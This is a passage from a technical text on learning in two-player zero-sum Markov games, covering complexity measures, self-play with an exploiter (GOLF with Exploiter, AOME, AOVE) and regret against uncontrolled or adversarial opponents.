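In a bilinear class, the average residual under a policy is the inner product of a vector that depends only on that policy and a vector that depends on the candidate and the policy it evaluates. The information gain is the largest log-determinant that $K$ episodes can produce in the ellipsoid argument, summed over the steps. The witness rank in the third row is stricter than the two-player version because its factorisation must hold for every pure joint policy. None of these results shows the converse, that a small decoupling coefficient implies a small Eluder-type dimension or witness rank.

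### Tabular, linear, kernel and rich-observation games

The next table lists bounds for two-player games from *The Power of Exploiter* and, for generalized linear classes, from Huang and colleagues. It omits constants.

| Game and function class | Measure | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, $S$ states | Bellman-Eluder | $SAB\log(1+1/\epsilon)$ |
| Complete linear class, $d$ features | Bellman-Eluder | $d\log(1+R/\epsilon)$ |
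| Generalized linear, slope between $c_1$ and $c_2$ | Self-play Minimax Eluder | $d\,(c_2/c_1)^2\log\big(c_2R/(c_1\epsilon)\big)$ |
| Complete kernel class | Bellman-Eluder | effective dimension |
| Rich observations, $m$ hidden states | V-type Bellman-Eluder | $m\log(1+1/\epsilon)$ |

The tabular bound grows with the product of the players' action counts, as the table itself does. The logarithm in the tabular row is unnecessary when counting single points, since no point can appear twice in an independent sequence. The bound for a linear class avoids growing with the number of joint actions only if the features share information across them. If each state and joint action has its own feature, then $d=SAB$ and the linear class has no advantage over the tabular one.

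A kernel class can have infinitely many features, so counting them is useless. The effective dimension instead measures how long the determinant can keep growing. At scale $\epsilon$ it is the smallest $m$ such that every choice of feature vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ satisfies

$$\frac1m\log\det\Big(I+\frac1{\epsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_iz_i^\top\Big)\le\frac1e\approx0.37.$$

In the ellipsoid argument, each independent input adds more than $\log(3/2)\approx0.41$ to the logarithm of the determinant. Once a sequence is so long that the average increase cannot exceed 0.37, its inputs cannot all be independent. The effective dimension can be small if most feature coordinates are tiny, because those coordinates barely change the determinant.

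In a rich-observation game, the players see one of a great many observations, and an unknown decoding function maps each to one of $m$ hidden states. Observations with the same hidden state have the same rewards and transitions, and are equally likely to appear. The average of any function of the observation is then an inner product of two vectors with $m$ entries, one giving the probability of each hidden state and the other the function's average in that state, so the linear argument applies with $m$ in place of $d$. The argument needs the V-type dimension because policies may choose actions based on details of the observation that the hidden state does not capture. This dimension does not depend on the action counts, but the number of episodes includes a factor of $AB$.

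A similar argument applies to kernel feature selection, where the learner receives a set of candidate feature maps but does not know which one makes the rewards and transitions linear. *The Power of Exploiter* bounds the V-type dimension by the effective dimension of the true features, no matter how many candidates there are. The threshold $\beta$ still depends logarithmically on the number of candidates.

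### Neural networks

Huang and colleagues bound the dimension for neural networks so wide that training hardly changes their internal features. With suitable initialisation and learning rates, such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its neural tangent features, the gradients of its output with respect to its weights. The kernel bound then applies, with the information gain of the neural tangent kernel determining its size, plus an error that vanishes as the width grows. The result does not cover networks that learn new features during training.

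No small bound can hold for neural networks in general, as a single neuron shows. Consider the functions

$$g_w(x)=\max\{0,\;w^\top x-\tfrac12\},$$

where $x$ is a unit vector in 24 dimensions and $\|w\|\le1$. In 24 dimensions there are 196,560 unit vectors that are all at least 60 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is at most $\tfrac12$. Setting $w$ equal to one of them gives a function that is $\tfrac12$ there and 0 at all the others. For any scale below $\tfrac12$, the Eluder dimension is therefore at least 196,560, although the neuron has only 24 weights. The bound for generalized linear classes does not help, because the neuron's slope is 0 on part of its input range, which makes $c_1=0$.

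This is a smaller version of the game with a million joint actions. If the 196,560 vectors represent the available joint actions and only one of them, chosen at random, carries a reward, any learner has to try about half of them on average before finding it. However, the Eluder dimension is a worst-case measure, and a network may be trained on a game whose reward is not hidden this way.

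## Self-play with an exploiter

A small Eluder dimension limits how often the players' predictions can be far off at the joint actions they try, but it doesn't limit errors at joint actions they never try. Optimism can lead two players to avoid the joint actions where those errors occur. The game below has one state and one step. Each cell lists the max-player's true payoff first and its payoff under a wrong candidate second.

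| | Min-player plays column 1 | Min-player plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Max-player plays row 1** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Max-player plays row 2** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The true game has value 0.4, which the max-player secures by playing row 2. Under the wrong candidate, row 1 earns at least 0.5 against either column, so the game appears to have value 0.5, and global optimism selects this candidate over the true function. If both players follow its equilibrium, they play row 1 and column 1 in every episode and observe the predicted 0.5, so they never find the error. Value regret does not reveal it either, because the max-player earns 0.1 more per episode than the true value of the game. But a min-player who switched to column 2 would reduce the payoff of row 1 to 0, so the exploitability regret grows by 0.4 per episode.

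*The Power of Exploiter* fixes this by making the min-player an exploiter, which looks for the most damaging reply to the max-player's current policy rather than for its own equilibrium policy. It chooses this reply using the surviving candidate under which that policy does worst. Against row 1, the min-player can hold the payoff to 0.5 under the wrong candidate and to 0 under the true function. The exploiter therefore uses the true function and plays column 2, where the payoff is 0 but the wrong candidate predicts 0.6. Each such episode adds 0.36 to the wrong candidate's squared loss. With a threshold of $\beta=10$, the learner eliminates that candidate after 28 episodes, and the max-player moves to row 2. The total exploitability regret is 11.2, however long the players continue.

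The exploiter can also act on a wrong candidate. Suppose a third candidate is correct except that it assigns 0.1 to row 2 and column 2. Once the max-player has moved to row 2, the exploiter acts on this candidate and observes 0.4 instead of the predicted 0.1. The learner needs 112 episodes to eliminate the candidate. The max-player loses nothing in these episodes because row 2 is already optimal, but until they are over, the learner cannot rule out that an opponent could hold row 2 to 0.1.

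The exploiter has to be optimistic about its own payoff, which means being pessimistic about the max-player's. Replying to whichever candidate fits the data best is not enough. Until someone plays column 2, the wrong candidate fits as well as the true function, and an exploiter that chose the wrong candidate would play column 1 forever.

### How GOLF with Exploiter works

The idea of an exploiter came from AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II. *The Power of Exploiter* combines this idea with the single-learner algorithm GOLF to form GOLF with Exploiter. The algorithm stores every transition the players have seen and uses a fixed threshold $\beta$ and stopping tolerance $\Delta$. Episode $k$ goes as follows.

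1. The learner forms the confidence set $\mathcal C$ with the corrected squared Bellman loss, using the value of the matrix game at the next state in the targets. It picks the candidate $f^k\in\mathcal C$ with the highest game value at $s_1$ and records that value as $\overline V^k$.
2. The max-player adopts $\mu^k=\mu_{f^k}$, the max-min policy of $f^k$.
3. The learner forms a second confidence set $\mathcal C^{\mu^k}$ from the same transitions. The targets now contain $V_{f,h+1}^{\mu^k}(s')$, the candidate's value for $\mu^k$ against its worst reply.
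4. From $\mathcal C^{\mu^k}$ the learner picks the candidate $\tilde f^k$ that gives $\mu^k$ the lowest value at $s_1$, and records that value as $\underline V^k$. The exploiter's policy $\nu^k$ is the worst reply to $\mu^k$ under $\tilde f^k$ at every state.
5. If $\overline V^k-\underline V^k<\Delta$, the algorithm stops and returns $\mu^k$.
6. Otherwise the players follow $(\mu^k,\nu^k)$ for one episode, and the learner adds the $H$ new transitions to its data.

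A one-step game has no future values, so the two confidence sets coincide, as in the example. In longer games, the exploiter needs its own set. Suppose the first step always leads to a round of matching pennies. With enough data, the functions left in $\mathcal C$ assign the first step a value of about 0.5, which is correct for equilibrium play. But the min-player can hold a max-player who always shows heads to 0, and no function in $\mathcal C$ gives that value.

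The learner can test candidates for a policy $\mu^k$ that it has never played. The next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, so old transitions remain valid data for a new policy. The exploiter's problem is simpler than the max-player's because, with $\mu^k$ fixed, the exploiter faces a Markov decision process. Its average payoff is linear in its action probabilities, so it can respond optimally with a single action at each state.

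For games with rich observations, the paper uses a variant that takes uniformly random actions at the tested step. Each round runs $H$ episodes, one for each step, and keeps only the tested transition from each. The paper calls the resulting bound a pseudo-regret bound because it excludes the players' losses while acting at random.

Neither the optimisation over $\mathcal C$ nor the one over $\mathcal C^{\mu^k}$ has an efficient solution for general classes. The tabular and deep-learning versions in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explore in simpler ways.

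### Trapping the regret between two estimates

Write $\pi^k=(\mu^k,\nu^k)$ for the policies that the players follow in episode $k$. Suppose first that the function classes fit the game exactly. With high probability, $\mathcal C$ then contains $Q^\star$ and $\mathcal C^{\mu^k}$ contains $Q^{\mu^k,\dagger}$ in every episode. Since the learner takes the highest value in one set and the lowest in the other,

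$$\underline V^k\;\le\;V_1^{\mu^k,\dagger}(s_1)\;\le\;V_1^\star(s_1)\;\le\;\overline V^k.$$

The exploitability of $\mu^k$ is therefore at most the gap $\overline V^k-\underline V^k$. To bound the gap, we insert what the two policies actually earn against each other:

$$\overline V^k-\underline V^k=\big[\overline V^k-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)\big]+\big[V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)-\underline V^k\big].$$

The upper estimate $\overline V^k$ is the value that $f^k$ assigns to $\mu^k$ against the worst reply under $f^k$. The exploiter may choose a different reply, and $f^k$ can only assign $\mu^k$ a higher payoff against that one. At every state,

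$$V_{f^k,h}(s)\le\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu_h^k(s),\,b\sim\nu_h^k(s)}\big[f_h^k(s,a,b)\big].$$

Applying this one step at a time turns the difference between the estimate and the true payoff into Bellman residuals:

$$\overline V^k-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\big[(f_h^k-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}^k)(s_h,a_h,b_h)\big].$$

For the exploiter's estimate, write $\tilde\delta_h^k$ for the residual of $\tilde f^k$ at step $h$ under the operator $\mathcal T_h^{\mu^k}$. The expansion is now an equality, because $\nu^k$ is exactly the worst reply under $\tilde f^k$:

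$$V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)-\underline V^k=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\big[\tilde\delta_h^k(s_h,a_h,b_h)\big].$$

Both sums are averages over the paths that the players follow. In the bonus argument, unrolling the value of $\mu^k$ against its true best response would give averages over paths that the players do not follow. Here the players follow an estimated best response, which replaces the true one in the analysis.

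In the opening example, the exploiter plays column 2 against row 1. The wrong candidate has a residual of 0.6 there, and the exploiter's candidate has a residual of 0. The gap $\overline V^k-\underline V^k$ is 0.5, which is within the bound. When the third candidate misleads the exploiter about row 2, the max-player's candidate has a residual of 0 and the exploiter's has a residual of $-0.3$, the negative of the gap.

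The confidence sets ensure that the squared residuals of $f^k$ and $\tilde f^k$ on past episodes sum to at most order $\beta$ at every step. For each step and estimate, the counting lemma then bounds the sum of the residuals on new episodes by order $\sqrt{d\beta K}$. There are $2H$ such sums, so the regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{d\beta K}$. The dimension $d$ has to cover the policy pairs the algorithm can play, which explains the choice of distributions in the multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension.

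The exploiter's confidence set complicates the proof because the policy $\mu^k$ depends on the data, so the error bound for $\mathcal C^{\mu^k}$ must hold for every policy the learner might have chosen. A class of $|\mathcal F|$ candidates yields at most $|\mathcal F|$ policies, so the number of combinations to check rises from $|\mathcal F|$ to at most $|\mathcal F|^2$, and its logarithm at most doubles. This argument does not apply directly to an infinite class, because two nearly identical candidates can yield very different policies. In the paper, the algorithm therefore runs on a finite covering of the class, which leaves finitely many policies, and the proof treats the covering error as a small misfit between the class and the game.

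Wei Xiong and colleagues use the same two-player structure with posterior sampling and call the exploiter a booster. They split the regret into a main-agent part, $V_1^\star-V_1^{\pi^k}$, and a booster part, $V_1^{\pi^k}-V_1^{\mu^k,\dagger}$. When both players in the opening example follow the wrong candidate, the main-agent part is $-0.1$ per episode and the booster part is 0.5. The max-player's optimism controls the main-agent part whatever the min-player does, but only the exploiter's learning controls the booster part. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) also covers two-player zero-sum games, with an objective that combines estimation, planning and exploration.

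### The regret and sample bounds

The regret theorem for GOLF with Exploiter assumes that the total reward per episode is at most 1, that $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are finite, and that realizability and completeness hold up to errors $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}$ at every state and joint action. The threshold $\beta$ includes the usual allowance for misfit, of order $K(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}^2+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}^2)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret then satisfies

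$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big[V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\mu^t,\dagger}(s_1)\big]\le O\big(H\sqrt{dk\beta}\big)\qquad\text{for every }k\le K,$$

where $d$ is the multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension at scale $1/K$.

The stopping rule turns this into a guarantee for a single policy, so the learner does not have to pick a policy at random or mix all the policies it has played. If the classes fit exactly, then on the same high-probability event, a gap below $\Delta$ implies that $\mu^k$ is a $\Delta$-approximate Nash policy. The proof of the regret bound shows that the average gap over $K$ episodes is at most of order $H\sqrt{d\beta/K}+\varepsilon$, with the dimension now measured at scale $\varepsilon/H$. At least one episode has a gap no larger than the average, so the algorithm stops within $K$ episodes if $\Delta$ is a suitable multiple of this bound.

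When the classes do not fit exactly, the policy that the algorithm returns has exploitability of order

$$\varepsilon+H\sqrt d\,(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}),\qquad\text{provided that } K\ge C\,\frac{H^2d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{H|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|d}{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $C$. With $H=10$, $d=20$, a logarithm of 30 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this requires about six million episodes before constants.

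The misfit term comes from substituting $\beta$ into the regret bound. The part of $\beta$ that grows like $K\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}^2$ contributes regret of order $HK\sqrt d\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}$, which is a constant loss per episode. For $H=10$ and $d=20$, the factor $H\sqrt d$ is about 45. Misfits that add up to 0.001 therefore reduce accuracy by about 0.045, and misfits that add up to 0.01 reduce it by about 0.45, nearly half the range of possible values. Setting $\beta$ also requires a bound on the misfits. If $\beta$ is too small, the learner may eliminate the best approximation to $Q^\star$, and then $\overline V^k$ may fall well below the value of the game.

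### Alternate optimism with models

Huang and colleagues independently arrived at the same asymmetric scheme a few weeks later and call it alternate optimism. They take the idea from Wei and colleagues, whose algorithm is for tabular games that never restart. In its self-play version, the min-player picks its own optimistic model after seeing the max-player's policy. If play reaches every state within $D$ steps on average under any two stationary policies, the max-player uses policies that are not $\varepsilon$-optimal for at most about $D^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ steps, plus a term that does not depend on $\varepsilon$, where $A$ counts joint actions. If each player is only guaranteed to have some policy that reaches any given state within $D$ steps, the bound is of order $DS^2A/\varepsilon^3$.

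The model-based algorithm of Huang and colleagues, AOME (Alternate Optimistic Model Elimination), works with a class $\mathcal M$ of candidate models. Write $V_M^{\mu,\nu}$ for the value of two policies at $s_1$ in model $M$. In each round the learner finds

$$M_1^k=\arg\max_{M}\;\max_\mu\min_\nu V_M^{\mu,\nu},\qquad M_2^k=\arg\min_{M}\;\min_\nu V_M^{\mu^k,\nu}$$

among the surviving models. The policy $\mu^k$ is the max-player's equilibrium policy in $M_1^k$, and $\nu^k$ is the best response to it in $M_2^k$. If the true model has survived, then

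$$V_{M_2^k}^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\le V_1^{\mu^k,\dagger}(s_1)\le V_1^\star(s_1)\le V_{M_1^k}^{\mu^k,\nu^k}.$$

To check both predictions, AOME has the players follow $(\mu^k,\nu^k)$ for about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, and averages the total reward per episode. If this average is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both models' predictions, the predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the exploitability of $\mu^k$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and the algorithm stops.

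If one prediction differs from the batch estimate by more than $\varepsilon/2$, the learner can find a step where the model is wrong. Huang and colleagues prove a simulation lemma showing that any candidate model's error in predicting $V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}$ equals the sum of its average Bellman errors at the $H$ steps. The batch estimates the true value to within $\varepsilon/8$, so the model's error is at least $3\varepsilon/8$, and its average Bellman error is at least $3\varepsilon/(8H)$ at some step. The learner estimates each of these Bellman errors to within $\varepsilon/(8H)$ and finds a step where the estimate is at least $\varepsilon/(4H)$. It then collects a second, larger batch with the same two policies, computes the witnessed misfit of every surviving model at that step, and discards the models whose misfit is too large.

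With $W$ for the witness rank, the ellipsoid argument limits the number of rounds to about $HW$. Huang and colleagues use about $H^2WA/(\kappa\varepsilon)^2$ episodes per round, where $A$ is now the number of actions each player has and $\kappa$ is the constant in the definition of witness rank. Multiplying the two gives a total of order

$$\frac{H^3W^2A}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{T|\mathcal W||\mathcal M|}{\delta}$$

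episodes, where $T$ is the bound on the number of rounds and $\mathcal W$ is the class of test functions. The theorem assumes realizability and test functions rich enough for the misfit test. If $W$ and $d$ are equal and $\kappa=1$, the bound exceeds that of GOLF with Exploiter by a factor of about $HWA$, much of it because AOME needs fresh batches. The bound also concerns the number of episodes rather than regret. In exchange, AOME needs no completeness assumption on a class of value functions.

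### Alternate optimism with value functions

AOVE (Alternate Optimistic Value Elimination), the value-based algorithm in the same paper, receives a class $\Pi$ of policies in addition to the class $\mathcal F$ of value functions. Its confidence set contains pairs $(\mu,f)$. A pair belongs to the set if $f$ passes the corrected squared-loss test for the policy $\mu$, with $V_{f,h+1}^{\mu}$ in the targets and $\mathcal F$ itself as the auxiliary class. In each episode the learner chooses

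$$(\mu^k,f^k)=\arg\max_{(\mu,f)}V_{f,1}^{\mu}(s_1),\qquad g^k=\arg\min_{g:\,(\mu^k,g)\text{ in the set}}V_{g,1}^{\mu^k}(s_1),$$

and the min-player follows the worst reply to $\mu^k$ under $g^k$.

AOVE never uses the Nash operator. Both $f^k$ and $g^k$ estimate the value of $\mu^k$ against its best response, and the true value lies between them. The regret in an episode is therefore at most the learner's remaining uncertainty about the policy it is about to play.

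Requiring $(\mu^k,g)$ to belong to the set ties the exploiter's function to the max-player's policy. In AOME, the exploiter may choose any surviving model regardless of $\mu^k$, because a model that predicts next states accurately can evaluate every policy, whereas a value function is usually consistent with only some policies.

The game that leads to matching pennies shows why each function must be tied to its policy. A function that assigns 0 to the first step is correct for a max-player who always shows heads, so it belongs in the set, paired with that policy. If the exploiter could also use this function when the max-player tosses a fair coin, its lower estimate would be 0 for a policy that guarantees 0.5. More data would never remove the function, because it is correct for its own policy, so the gap between the estimates would stay at 0.5. A correct model cannot cause this error, since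 planning in it gives 0 for "always heads" and 0.5 for the fair coin. GOLF with Exploiter has the same safeguard as AOVE, because it forms a new $\mathcal C^{\mu^k}$ for each policy.

AOVE measures regret against the best policy in $\Pi$, and it allows the min-player to respond only with policies from $\Pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{K\,d_\Pi\,\log\frac{\mathcal N(\mathcal F)\,\mathcal N(\Pi)\,HK}{\delta}},$$

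where $d_\Pi$ is the self-play Minimax Eluder dimension, which counts the residuals for every policy in $\Pi$, and $\mathcal N$ denotes covering numbers at scale $1/K$. Two policies are close for this purpose if every candidate function gives them almost the same average payoff at every state and against every opposing action. The class $\mathcal F$ must contain $Q^{\mu,\dagger}$ for every $\mu\in\Pi$ and be closed under $\mathcal T_h^{\mu}$ for every $\mu\in\Pi$.

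If $\Pi$ contains only the policies that candidates in a finite class $\mathcal F$ induce, $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ is of the same order as $\log|\mathcal F|$, and the guarantee is comparable to that of GOLF with Exploiter. A larger $\Pi$ gives the learner a stronger benchmark but makes every other part of the theorem more demanding. If $\Pi$ contains all policies, $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ generally grows in proportion to the number of states, a dependence the function class was meant to avoid. Huang and colleagues conjecture that some dependence on $\log\mathcal N(\Pi)$ is unavoidable when the policy class is arbitrary.

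A small $\Pi$ can also leave a gap that learning cannot close. In matching pennies, suppose $\Pi$ contains only "always heads" and "always tails". The max-player can then guarantee a payoff of only 0, while the min-player cannot guarantee to keep that payoff below 1. Even if both players learn the best policies in $\Pi$, their combined exploitability is 1. Huang and colleagues separate out this fixed part of the gap before they bound the rest.

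The table below compares the requirements and guarantees of the three algorithms. It omits constants and logarithms, except those in $\beta$ and the covering numbers.

| Algorithm | What the learner eliminates | What the classes must contain | Guarantee for the max-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLF with Exploiter | Value functions, in one set for the Nash operator and one for $\mu^k$ | $Q^\star$, $Q^{\mu_f,\dagger}$ and, in $\mathcal G$, the images under $\mathcal T_h$ and $\mathcal T_h^{\mu_f}$ | Regret $H\sqrt{dK\beta}$ |
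| AOVE | Pairs of a policy and a value function | $Q^{\mu,\dagger}$ and the images under $\mathcal T_h^{\mu}$, for all $\mu\in\Pi$ | Regret $H\sqrt{d_\Pi K\log(\mathcal N(\mathcal F)\mathcal N(\Pi))}$ relative to $\Pi$ |
| AOME | Models | The true model, and test functions that detect every Bellman error | $H^3W^2A/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes |

### The cost of asymmetry

Each of these algorithms certifies only the max-player's policy. The exploiter's policy is a reply to one particular opponent and may do very badly against others. In matching pennies, once the max-player has settled on a fair coin, every reply gives it an expected payoff of 1/2, so the exploiter may show heads in every episode. The two estimates agree and the algorithm stops, but a max-player that knew this could earn 1 instead of 1/2. AOME returns both $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ when it stops, although its theorem covers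 only $\mu^k$.

To obtain a policy for the min-player, the learner runs the algorithm again with the roles exchanged. The min-player acts on the candidate that gives the game the lowest value, and the max-player becomes the exploiter. *The Power of Exploiter* notes that by symmetry this takes the same number of samples, so the total doubles. For this run, the value class must contain the Q-functions of the min-player's candidate policies against their best responses, and completeness must hold for the operators that evaluate those policies. The transitions from the original run are still valid data and the learner can keep them, but the worst-case bound does not assume they are useful.

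The bonus-based algorithm Nash-VI avoids the second run because the gap between its upper and lower estimates bounds both players' exploitability at once. To do this, it needs estimates that are valid at every state and shared randomness while the players learn. Self-play with an exploiter needs neither, and the two players randomise independently throughout. Wei and colleagues argue that concentrating on one player's policy at a time can make sampling rather efficient. The data need to cover only the replies that might hurt the current $\mu^k$, whereas a symmetric method must also search for ways to exploit the min-player.

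The exploiter must know $\mu^k$ before the episode begins and must play replies that test it, even when those replies lose. An algorithm that controls both players can meet these requirements, but an independent opponent may never play the reply that exposes the max-player's mistake.

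## Playing against an opponent the learner does not control

When the learner controls only the max-player, it has no exploiter to choose $\nu^k$. *The Power of Exploiter* therefore lets the opponent choose $\nu^k$ and leaves the rest of its self-play algorithm, GOLF with Exploiter, unchanged. The resulting algorithm is essentially the same as ONEMG (Optimistic Nash Elimination for Markov Games), which Huang and colleagues designed for this setting.

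### When the learner sees the opponent's actions

ONEMG chooses $\mu^k$ as in self-play and updates its confidence set for the Nash operator with the actions and transitions it observes. The opponent can play any policy, including one chosen after seeing $\mu^k$.

The proof uses the max-player's half of the self-play argument, which holds whatever the min-player does. This argument bounds value regret by the sum of the chosen candidates' Nash residuals along the paths played. If the function classes fit the game exactly, this sum is at most of order $H\sqrt{dK\log\mathcal N}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal N$ is the covering number and $d$ is the online Bellman-Eluder (or Minimax Eluder) dimension.

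The assumptions are weaker than in self-play because the learner never estimates how exploitable its policy is. The function class must contain $Q^\star$ but need not contain the Q-functions of other policies against their best responses. Completeness has to hold only for the Nash operator.

In return, the learner gets no guarantee about its policy. In the earlier game where a wrong candidate overrates row 1 against column 2, an opponent who always plays column 1 keeps the learner on row 1 forever. The learner never finds out that column 2 would reduce its payoff to 0. *The Power of Exploiter* notes that no algorithm can avoid this problem, since a very weak opponent may never reveal what the learner needs to know.

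The learner is still protected if the opponent improves. If the opponent switches to column 2 after a million episodes, the learner moves to row 2 after 28 more, the same number as against an exploiter. This delay is the same however late the switch comes. If the opponent instead plays a best response to $\mu^k$ in every episode, value regret equals exploitability regret, and the learner's policies are close to Nash on average.

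### Competing with the best fixed policy

Value regret gives the learner no reason to exploit a weak opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the $K$ episodes and paper for the second. If a win scores 1, a loss $-1$ and a tie 0, equilibrium play scores 0 on average, while always playing paper scores $K/2$ in total.

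External regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, chosen from a benchmark class $\Phi$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{ext}}(K)=\max_{\mu\in\Phi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^{\mu,\nu^k}(s_1)-V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1)\Big].$$

If $\Phi$ contains all Markov policies, external regret is at least as large as value regret, because an equilibrium policy earns at least $V_1^\star$ against every opponent. In matrix games, exponential-weights algorithms such as EXP3 achieve external regret of order $\sqrt K$. The same rate is possible in a Markov game if the opponent sticks to one Markov policy, since the learner then faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

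Other opponents can make the problem exponentially hard. The next table gives results from Liu, Wang and Jin, omitting constants and logarithms, for games with $S$ states, $A$ joint actions and rewards of at most 1 per step. A general policy may depend on the episode's full history so far, and $\Psi$ is a finite set of opponent policies that the learner does not know in advance.

| What the learner sees | Benchmark | Opponent | External regret |
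|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Markov policies | One fixed general policy | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}$ |
| Actions | Markov policies | $H$ Markov policies, chosen at random | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$ |
| Actions, then the policy | Markov policies | Any general policies | At most $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$ |
| Actions, then the policy | General policies | Policies from $\Psi$ | At most $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+\sqrt{\lvert\Psi\rvert H^3SAK}+\lvert\Psi\rvert H\sqrt K$ |
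| Actions, then the policy | General policies | $2^H$ Markov policies | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}$ |

The first lower bound holds because an opponent with memory can reproduce the behavior of a process with a hidden state. Suppose the opponent's action alone determines the next state at every second step. An opponent who remembers the whole episode can then generate each new state with the same probability as the hidden-state process would. Some problems with hidden states take exponentially many episodes to learn. Seeing the opponent's actions does not help, because they give no information beyond the next state. In the second row, the hidden quantity is which of the $H$ policies the opponent drew for the current episode.

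The learner can do better if the opponent reveals its policy $\nu^k$ after each episode, because the learner can then estimate the value of any other policy against $\nu^k$. Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm for the third row, OP-EXP3, keeps a probability for every policy in $\Phi$ and draws one at random to play. After the episode, it uses the empirical transitions and a count-based bonus to compute an optimistic estimate of each policy's value against $\nu^k$, then raises the probability of policies with high estimates. With high probability, these estimates do not undervalue the benchmark policy. Overestimates affect the regret bound only through the bonuses along the paths played.

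The best general policy in hindsight is a best response to some mixture of the opponent's past policies, so the algorithm for the fourth row considers only optimistic best responses to such mixtures. It restarts when a new opponent policy appears or when some visit count has doubled. Its regret stays sublinear as long as the number of distinct opponent policies grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$.

The last row comes from a game with one state and two actions per player, where the learner earns 1 if the players' actions match at the final step. In each episode the opponent plays a new random string of $H$ bits, so no learner can expect to earn more than 1/2 per episode. With $H=30$ and 1,000 episodes, it is very unlikely that any two strings share their first 29 bits. A policy chosen in hindsight can therefore map the first 29 bits of each string to the correct final action, which earns 1 in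 nearly every episode. The learner's regret is about 500, even though it sees the full string after each episode.

Learning remains computationally hard even when the opponent's policies are revealed. Liu, Wang and Jin show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret of at most $\mathrm{poly}(S,A,H)\cdot K^{1-c}$ for any constant $c>0$, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. This holds even if the learner knows the transitions and the opponent draws from a known set of about $H$ Markov policies.

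The learner can also use general function classes when the opponent reveals its policies. DORIS, the algorithm in *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022), achieves external regret of order $\sqrt K$ by updating a probability distribution over policies.

### When the opponent's actions are hidden

ONEMG cannot run if the learner does not see the opponent's actions, because its squared loss evaluates each candidate at the triple $(s,a,b)$. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that no algorithm can identify the transition kernel in this setting, even from infinitely many episodes. If an action leads to each of two states half the time, the kernel may be random, or the opponent may be choosing the next state by tossing a coin, which it can stop doing at any time.

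Tian and colleagues also prove that external regret is at least of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ in this setting. Their game has two states at each step, and a secret string of $H$ bits, the same in every episode, determines the correct action in each state. The opponent chooses afresh at random which of the two states lies on the path to the reward. To the learner, transitions look like coin tosses whether or not it is on the path, so it can tell whether all its choices were correct only from the final reward. It must in effect search $2^H$ combinations, about a billion when $H=30$, for the one that wins.

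Value regret is still within reach. Tian and colleagues' algorithm, V-OL, keeps one value estimate for each step and state, with no entry for the players' actions. At every state it runs a separate bandit algorithm, which learns to choose among the learner's actions from the payoffs that follow. On the $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, it updates the value by

$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r_h+V_{h+1}(s')+b_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{GH+1}{GH+t},$$

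where $b_t$ is a bonus and $G\ge1$ sets how strongly the estimate favours recent visits. Up to logarithms and a term that does not grow with $K$, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK}+\frac{KH}{G}.$$

$S$ is the largest number of states at any one step, and $A$ now counts only the learner's own actions. An earlier self-play version of the algorithm uses $G=1$, which makes the second term linear in $K$. Letting $G$ grow like $K^{1/3}$ balances the two terms and gives regret of order $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ for large $K$. The average regret per episode then falls like $K^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes, instead of the four times needed at the usual $\sqrt K$ rate.

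The bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has, so it extends easily to games with many players. The learner can treat all the others as a single opponent whose actions are their joint actions. The benchmark is then the payoff the learner could guarantee even if the others all colluded against it, which is no more than it would earn at any Nash equilibrium.

### Adapting to a steady opponent

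A rate of $K^{2/3}$ is disappointing when the opponent never changes its policy, since a learner can then achieve external regret of order $\sqrt K$. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, introduce a benchmark that covers both cases. The empirical Nash value allows the opponent, at each state, only the action distributions that it has used there in one of the $K$ episodes:

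$$V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)=\max_p\min_{k\le K}\mathbb E_{a\sim p,\,b\sim\nu_h^k(s)}\big[(r_h+P_hV_{h+1}^{\mathrm{emp}})(s,a,b)\big].$$

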